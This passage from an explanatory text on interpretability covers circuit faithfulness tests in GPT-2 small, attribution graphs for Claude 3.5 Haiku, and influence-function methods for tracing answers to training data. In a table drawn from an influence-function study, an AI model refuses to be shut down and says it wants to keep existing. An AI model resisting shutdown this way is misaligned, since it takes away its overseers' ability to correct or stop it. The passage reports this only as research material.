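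| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. Patching them greatly reduced the logit difference, and on average they gave the right name an attention weight of 0.59. The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For each of the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

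To test what kind of signal the S-inhibition heads carry, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences in which the two names in the opening clause had swapped places. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit on average. When the patched outputs came from sentences with different names in the original positions, the difference fell only to 2.45. These heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first stood and, to a lesser extent, which name it was, information that an attention map could not have shown.

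Other parts of the explanation are less well supported. Wang and colleagues did not complete all the checks they wanted on the duplicate token and induction heads, and they only speculate that the negative name movers protect the model from overconfident mistakes. They also left the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. The model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed, so the 26 heads could not do it by themselves.

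### Three tests, and the heads that take over

The researchers tested the circuit on its own by mean-ablating the heads outside it, which means replacing each head's output with its average over corrupted sentences from the same template. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name. They did this separately at each word, so they could keep a head at one word and ablate it at another. The circuit keeps 1.1% of these head and word position pairs.

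Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit and *K* a set of heads. *C*∖*K* is the circuit with those heads also knocked out, *M*∖*K* is the model with them knocked out, and *F* is the average logit difference. Wang and colleagues define three tests.

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond in the same way to damage.
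- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some *K* for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. Every head should matter, at least when certain others are missing. The smallest effect was about 1% of the model's logit difference.

This use of "faithfulness" is narrower than the general one. It compares only outputs, as fidelity does for a surrogate.

The backup heads show why the completeness test is necessary. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference, to their surprise, fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout caused this. Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

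In a simpler case, suppose a model contains two identical sets of heads, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and either can produce the full logit difference of 3.5 on its own. A researcher finds only *C*₁.

| | Whole model | Circuit containing only *C*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further knocked out | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| *C*₁ knocked out | 3.5 | 0 |

The circuit matches the model perfectly in the first row, so it passes the faithfulness test. But someone who relied on the circuit would expect the model to fail without *C*₁, and the second row shows that it wouldn't. The words "prize" and "winner" caused the same problem in the spam filter.

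The researchers found something similar in GPT-2 small when they compared their published circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the negative name movers. The simpler circuit's output was closer to the model's, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, so it would be the better explanation if matching the output were the only test. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes showed that it was incomplete, while the larger circuit did well on these tests. The researchers then searched for the largest possible gap by adding heads to *K* one at a time. On this test, the hardest one, the larger circuit was also incomplete, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The simpler circuit did about equally badly.

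### Scores that change with the method

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with different methods. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by knocking out whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed individual connections and kept the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose from around the original 87% to well over 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores fell when they used outputs from single corrupted sentences instead of averages, and when they ignored the circuit's word positions.

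The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, which gives a score of 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher scores for their circuit.

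The example also shows that a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. They conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many single examples. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "Mary" in a particular sentence therefore can't rely on the 87%.

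Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if an explanation is about connections, the tester should remove connections. Other choices change what the tester is measuring. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that researchers had built directly from a known program to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing its signal with the signal from another text of the same length changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the position information, and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

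The same applies to GPT-2 small. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so it can identify the heads that choose between names but not the parts that determine that the next word should be a name. Replacing outputs with zeros would identify both, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. A faithfulness score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the method used to produce it, just as "high utilisation" was an unclear reason for refusing credit until the lender specified the comparison. In two tiny transformers with known circuits, three automatic methods all recovered the right circuit once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one. This suggests that some apparent failures to find a circuit are disagreements about what it should include.

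### Many explanations of one network

Even when researchers agree on a method, more than one explanation may pass its tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two layers of three internal units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can calculate XOR from simpler operations in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. A structural explanation should identify which calculation the network uses and where it carries out each step.

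The researchers first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its units as simple logical operations that matched the units' activity. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total across all the circuits.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for units that could represent their intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those units always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

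The first result is less worrying than the second because those 85 circuits only had to reproduce the outputs, and the backup heads had already shown that this requirement is too weak. Wang and colleagues' completeness test might eliminate some of the circuits. The second search, however, used interventions on internal parts, which are supposed to distinguish a real mechanism from a description that merely fits the outputs.

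Widening the internal layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. Training one network to compute several functions at once lowered the number, presumably because it left fewer units idle, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. These results come from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size needs to show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

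Whether this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. An engineer who only needs to predict or control the model may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about interventions that can activate "dormant pathways", routes through a network that it doesn't normally use. Critics said that explanations based on such interventions misrepresent the mechanism, and the method's defenders replied that their explanations still predicted and controlled behaviour. That defence doesn't help someone who wants to know which computation took place. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle the question either, because size did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a very different explanation.

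### Causal abstraction and shared benchmarks

Méloux and colleagues look to causal abstraction for a stricter standard. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes a simple algorithm and checks whether interventions on it have the same effects as interventions on the network. The matches in the XOR experiment met part of this standard. The full standard also requires the researcher to account for all of the network's internal states and show that any component left out has no effect. This would rule out circuits that ignore a backup, though Méloux and colleagues do not show that it would always leave a single explanation.

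Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example from arithmetic in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They hypothesise that language models add two-digit numbers by the schoolbook method, in which the ones digits produce a carry of 0 or 1 for the tens. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Doing the first sum with the carry from the second gives 32. To test a model, the researchers find internal activity that might represent the carry, copy it from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25, and see whether the model answers 32.

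They repeated this with many pairs of sums. Their best-performing method searches for the activity that most closely fits the hypothesis. At the best layer, the model's answer matched the schoolbook prediction 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and 35% in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller one from Google. The researchers also used easy multiple-choice science questions to test whether the models first locate the right option and then retrieve its letter. For the locating step, agreement reached 84% in Llama and 88% in Gemma. The carry explanation fits much less well, either because these models add in some other way or because the search missed the right activity.

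MIB also addresses the problem of changing scores by fixing the corrupted inputs for each task in advance. It tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates for each

*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

where *m* is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything knocked out. A circuit that does no better than ∅ scores 0, and one that matches the whole model scores 1. MIB turns these scores into two measures. The first is the area under *f* across all sizes, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between *f* and 1, which penalises any departure from the model. Leaving out the negative name movers could improve a circuit on the first measure and make it worse on the second. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work had often confused these two aims.

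On the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen circuits were 0.75 from the model on the second measure, while circuits from several methods were only 0.02 or 0.03 away. But a method can match the model closely without finding the right parts. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for this task, and measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Random ranking should score about 0.5, and the best method scored 0.81. The method that patched every connection individually scored only 0.28, although it had come within 0.02 of GPT-2 small. They suggest that this method sometimes does badly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

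*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on this benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team noticed that some connections appeared to help on one sample of the data and hurt on another, and removing them tended to bring the circuits closer to the models. Another team got good results by averaging several methods. A third method did very well on GPT-2 small, the most studied model, with a score of 0.02, but it scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit.

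A shared benchmark lets researchers compare methods and prevents them from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results. But its corrupted inputs still help define the task, so the benchmark can't establish that they test the right thing.

### Attribution graphs

Finding the circuit in GPT-2 small took a lot of manual work, and attention heads are awkward units for explanation because each may have many unrelated functions. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a different approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) breaks a model's activity into learned units, which are also called features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to something people can name, such as "Texas" or "in an acronym".

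To get these features, the researchers train a second network to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs. The training penalises both inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once. They then replace the MLPs with this network and keep the original attention heads. The resulting "replacement model" is a surrogate for the original's internal workings and, like any surrogate, may not match them. For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, on which it was more than 80% confident.

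To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to fit that one prompt. Wherever the imitation is inaccurate, they add an error term that makes up the difference, and they fix the attention weights at their original values. The adjusted model reproduces the original's output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

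An attribution graph is a diagram of the adjusted model's computation on the prompt. Its nodes are the words, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the link between them. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each word's first letter.

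The graph's error terms have no incoming arrows, so their contribution is unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. In the acronym example, "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, but the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention weights, which the graph doesn't explain. The full graph can also have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

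The researchers therefore test the graphs by strengthening or suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary, describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, though it doesn't show that the rest of the graph is right.

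### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example from this work, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and gets 95. When asked how, the model describes the schoolbook method, where 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. The attribution graph instead shows parallel paths, one estimating roughly how large the sum is and another working out its last digit. Together these give 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5.

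Here the self-explanation and the structural explanation describe the same computation differently. Anthropic's researchers have better evidence for the structural explanation, because it comes from the model's internal activity, and Anthropic presents the research as a way to learn more about a model than talking to it allows. But the graph could also be wrong. It describes a replacement model with error terms and fixed attention, and the part it leaves out could in principle include a carrying step. Researchers can also test the schoolbook description by looking for a carry inside the model, as Mueller and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma.

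In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a spiral shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much as someone turns the hands of a clock. This needn't conflict with the parallel paths in Claude. Different models may add differently, and a rotation could be how a model works out the last digit, since last digits repeat every ten numbers. Researchers would need to intervene on a single model to determine whether the two accounts conflict or describe the same process at different levels.

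### Predictions that could fail

Work from 2026 has focused on what makes a structural explanation trustworthy. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation should be refutable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. They think many current explanations fall short, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input but fails on a similar one. In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

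The paper's main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine article "el". Suppose that every doctor in its training set is male and every male is a doctor. A unit that makes the model choose "el" could then represent either "doctor" or "male", and only the first would imply that the model infers gender from profession. To tell which it is, a tester would need sentences unlike those in the training set, about female doctors or men with other jobs. This is a position paper and its standards are proposals, but the example shows that an intervention can confirm that a unit matters without showing what the unit represents.

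Explanations also tend to cover a model's successes better than its failures. When Mueller and colleagues test hypotheses such as the carry, they leave out every example the model gets wrong. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to GPT-2 small because the model also makes mistakes on the "Mary" task, getting 79.7% of the prompts right in that study. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted only whether the right name scored higher than the other one.

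The circuit's fame makes it harder to evaluate AI systems that carry out interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, and refers to the heads reported in earlier work. The response credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An AI system can evidently describe this circuit well from memory, without running an experiment, so a description that matches the published one is weak evidence that the system can find circuits in models nobody has studied.

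New predictions are harder to produce from memory, and Wang and colleagues made one in 2022. They predicted that if the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account of the circuit had not covered.

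## Tracing a language model's answer to its training data

The circuit in GPT-2 small shows how the model arrives at "Mary", but not which texts it learned to do so from. A publisher may want this information so that it can seek payment for what a model learned from its articles, and a developer may want it in order to delete the documents behind a harmful answer. If the explanation they rely on is unfaithful, the wrong publisher may be paid, or the harmful behaviour may remain after the deletion.

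### What "the answer came from this page" can mean

Suppose a language model completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", and someone says that a particular page in its training set is the source. That could mean three things.

| Reading | How to check it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The page matches the answer | Search the training set for the answer's words | The page may be about the George Washington Bridge |
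| The page supports the answer | Read the page and judge whether it states or implies the answer | The model may have learned the fact from other pages |
| The answer depends on the page | Train the model again without the page and give it the same prompt | The result may differ between training runs |

Only the claim that the answer depends on the page is a causal claim about training.

OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025 for the OLMo language models, finds only passages in the training text that repeat parts of an answer verbatim. Anyone can verify a match by comparing the two texts. A match does not show that the model got the words from that document, though readers will easily conclude that it does. The model might have written the same words without that document, and a document with different wording may have influenced the answer more.

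*DataDignity* (2026) trains a small network to score how well a document fits an answer, rather than searching for identical words. Its developers chose the version that most often ranked the right document in the top ten. A tool could pass this test without any information about what the model would have written had the document been missing from its training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) defines the aim of attribution as finding causal influence, not similar wording, and treats retraining without the documents as the true measure of that influence.

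### The influence function

Leave-one-out retraining directly tests whether an answer depends on a document, but scoring every document takes a separate training run for each. The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017, uses a single trained model to estimate the results of those runs.

Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over *N* examples. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example *z*. To study one example, we give it an extra weight ε and minimise

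(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ)

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/*N*, the extra term cancels *z*'s own share of the average, which has the same effect as leaving *z* out. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. If ε changes slightly, θ has to move so that the gradient stays zero, and calculus gives the rate at which it moves when ε is 0:

dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ)

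Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on *z* with respect to the parameters. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves and therefore how strongly the data constrain the parameters. Multiplying the rate by −1/*N* gives the estimated effect of leaving *z* out.

The calculation is simple for a model with one parameter, θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − *z*)². The best value of θ is the mean, 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we need the gradient of its loss, which is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian, which is 1. θ therefore changes at a rate of 6 as the weight on the 10 increases. Removing the 10 changes that weight by −¼, so the estimated change in θ is 6 × (−¼) = −1.5. Refitting the model without the 10 gives θ = 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, so the true change is −2.

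The estimate falls short because it follows a straight line, while the exact solution, θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), gets steeper as ε falls towards −¼. It steepens because the remaining numbers count for more as the 10 loses weight. This error shrinks as the training set grows. For a mean of *N* numbers, the estimate is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change, which is 75% here but 99.9% for a thousand numbers. Influence functions would therefore work very well for language models if this were the only problem.

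To get from the parameters to an answer, we choose a quantity *f* that describes the answer, such as the logarithm of the probability of "George Washington". The influence of *z* on it is

−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ)

A document scores high if learning it slightly better would also make the model more likely to give the answer. Like the gradient in a saliency map, the score is a rate of change, so it describes only the effect of small changes to the current model.

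### Influential documents in models of up to 52 billion parameters

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent. Within each layer, EK-FAC approximates the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its output, and then corrects the curvature along each direction separately. The researchers also added a constant, called damping, to make the approximate Hessian invertible, and they considered only the MLP parameters.

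They applied this to four pretrained models from Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries were prompts with completions, including simple facts, sums, computer code and conversations with an AI assistant. For most experiments they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the training text. The table shows some highly influential passages for the smallest and largest models.

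| Prompt and completion | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to be shut down and says it wants to continue existing | Texts on Anglican bishops and Israeli politics that share words such as "continue" and "existing" | A story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay |
| A sum about a girl who sells clips to her friends | A legal text about the clips on a lift | A worked calculation of how many friends each of four girls has |
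| An assistant, asked for false information, says Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada | Texts that share names such as "Nickelback" | Political satire |
| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | A text on inflation that names the index | A text on economic growth that names the index |

In the smallest model, influence often came from shared words, while in the largest it came more from shared themes. Simple facts were an exception: passages containing the required information were influential at every size. Language also mattered less in larger models. The researchers took the English passages that most influenced two of the answers and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same queries. This influence across languages, which a search for matching words could not find, was negligible in the smallest model and grew with size.

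Grosse and colleagues also used the prompt about the first president. One influential passage for the largest model discusses Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations. The excerpt they print calls him "President George Washington" but does not say he was the first. A passage can therefore be influential without supporting the answer.

However, a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A text that mentions George Washington and then says that he was the first president would have little influence for this prompt, although it states the same fact.

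The study doesn't support the conclusion that the assistant refused to be shut down because of the story about the spaceship's computer. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. For eight queries that the researchers plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They conclude that the model learned these answers from the combined effect of many passages. The assistant that gave the answers was also a larger model with further training, so the influence scores concern why the refusal was likely under smaller, pretrained models rather than why the assistant refused.

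The choice of examples also favours convincing ones. Passages that got nearly all of their influence from a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so the researchers marked them as spurious and usually showed the highest-ranked passage that remained. They say it is still unclear whether the excluded passages were errors or real influences. If some were real, the published lists make the models' sources look more sensible than they are.

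### Whether the estimates match retraining

Grosse and colleagues did not retrain their models without the influential passages, because this would have taken too much computation. Earlier tests on small networks gave reasons to doubt influence estimates. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained networks to classify iris flowers from a few measurements. The networks were small enough for them to calculate the Hessian exactly. They measured an example's true effect by removing it and continuing training from the finished parameters. They then checked whether the influence function had ranked the most influential examples correctly.

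For a network with one layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 when it was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, so a straight-line estimate became inaccurate sooner. Approximating the Hessian made little further difference. Language models are far wider and deeper than any of these networks, but that alone doesn't show how badly the estimates fail for them. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined the procedures that researchers use to validate the method.

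Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a more favourable interpretation. They split the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence function starts from the finished ones. A neural network has many equally good solutions, so the two can end up in different places.
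- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values, which retraining does not do.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The influence function follows a straight line, as in the estimate of −1.5 for the mean.
- Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

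The last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the others. Bae and colleagues therefore conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It concerns the parameters that minimise

(1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ + ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the finished parameters, *D*ᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example *i* has moved from its present output, and λ is the strength of the damping. In other words, how would the finished model change if we made it fit *z* slightly worse while keeping everything else about it as close as possible to what it is now?

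This defends the calculation but changes what a user can claim from it. Bae and colleagues point out that answering the new question still serves many of the old purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which training examples are pulling the model towards a wrong answer. But the publisher claims that the model would have turned out differently without its article, and an accurate answer to Bae and colleagues' question doesn't establish that.

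Grosse and colleagues used this question as their standard. They tested EK-FAC on a language model with 810 million parameters, and it agreed with the standard about as well as a much slower method did and better than simply comparing gradients. They did not examine how well the standard captures what happens in training, and they expect influence functions to miss developments such as the formation of complex circuits.

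### Predicting the effect of removing many examples

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also uses retraining, but with many examples removed at once, which makes the effects easier to measure.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each of which leaves out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a chosen test item.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. The total is the prediction for that subset.
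4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded losses.

As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes it, with *v*(*S*) for the measured result of training on subset *S* and τᵢ for the score of example *i*,

LDS = ρ({*v*(*S*ⱼ)}, {Σ τᵢ over all *i* in *S*ⱼ})

where *j* runs over the subsets. The score is 1 if the predictions put all the retrained models in the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than guesses.

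Datamodels fit their scores to retraining results of this kind, much as LIME fits its surrogate to altered inputs. They can capture a model's behaviour well, according to Zhang and colleagues, but fitting them takes too many training runs to be practical for large models. TRAK (2023) estimates similar scores from the compressed gradients of a few trained models. It replaces the network with a simpler problem that has a single best solution, for which the influence function is reliable. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the simpler problem represents the network.

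Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence function without assuming that training reached a minimum. They give each example *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, which is 1 if it is in the training set and 0 if it is not, and treat the final loss as a function *f* of all the weights. The prediction is

*f*(all weights 1) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ) × (*w*ᵢ − 1)

MAGIC calculates the slopes by working backwards through the entire training run. At each step, it uses the chain rule to calculate how the weight of each example in that step affected the parameters and, through them, the final loss. Adding up an example's contributions from all the steps gives its exact slope, though the prediction is still a straight line.

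Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For a small image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The changes TRAK and EK-FAC predicted were also so far from the right size that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. MAGIC became less accurate when they removed more of the data, such as 20%, because a straight line fits less well further from the starting point.

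*Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library for data attribution, repeated part of this work by training GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text. Its scores for MAGIC and EK-FAC, based on 400 retrained models and 50 test items, were comparable to the published ones, so the result doesn't depend on one group's code.

These scores are the best evidence that anyone can predict the effects of removing training data from a deep network, but they do not show where a language model learned its facts. The Gemma experiment concerned fine-tuning, a short second stage of training on instructions and answers. The model had already learned from its pretraining text, and MAGIC took that pretrained model as its starting point. Explaining a single answer takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. That is practical for an image classifier that trains in minutes, but hardly feasible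 for the pretraining of a large language model. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and researchers often have to adjust standard training procedures to achieve this.

### Tests on pretraining text in 2026

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining with a controlled experiment. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. If only the first model could do a task that depended on the property, the removed sentences were responsible. They then checked whether influence functions ranked these sentences highly. The models had the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

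Four of the properties were points of grammar. For example, a model should give a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself". For this property, the removed sentences were those with words like "himself". The other properties were facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings.

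Removing the relevant sentences had a limited effect on factual answers. The model trained on Wikipedia gave the correct answer for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text covered reasonably well. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that contained both names in a fact, and for rarer names also sentences with just one of them. The second model, trained without these sentences, was still correct on about 60% of the 660 (calculated from the study's figures). The search may have missed some relevant sentences, and some correct answers may be guesses, because the test offers a fixed list of answers. Even so, the answer often did not depend on a particular Wikipedia sentence that stated the fact, or even on all the sentences like it.

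The researchers ran the influence tests only on cases where the first model succeeded and the second failed. They looked at the ten most influential sentences in each case. To isolate the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The table shows the share of the ten that came from the removed sentences, for the best of three influence methods.

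| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, models trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, models trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

The removed sentences made up only a small part of the training text, so these shares are far better than chance. But an ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences for "himself" every time and did as well as the best influence method on word order in questions. Users also often have no matching wrong answer to subtract, and without one, the rankings for "himself" and for words such as "anymore" were no longer good enough.

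The low shares for facts are harder to interpret. With an EK-FAC-like method and the Wikipedia models, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a step in their calculation that gives very short texts too much weight. But some of the sentences with one name may have helped. A model trained on many sentences about Paris is more likely to answer "Paris" to any question. Similarly, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Retraining without these sentences would show which of them mattered, but the study tests only whether the influence methods find the sentences chosen in advance.

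The same ambiguity affects results from larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. They also cite a study in which keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that state a fact. These results show that influence functions are poor at finding supporting documents, but they count against the method as a causal explanation only if the answers depended on those documents. Studies that change the training data and observe the model provide more direct evidence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering training examples.

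### Randomness and groups of similar documents

Better approximations would not remove all the difficulties, because sometimes no single document is the right answer. One reason is that two training runs on identical data can differ by chance. Ilyas and Engstrom separate this random variation from the errors of the method. If *f* is the output of a retrained model and *f̂* the prediction, then on average over training runs

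average of (*f̂* − *f*)² = (*f̂* − average of *f*)² + variance of *f*

A better method can reduce the first term on the right but not the variance, because the variance comes from the randomness rather than the data.

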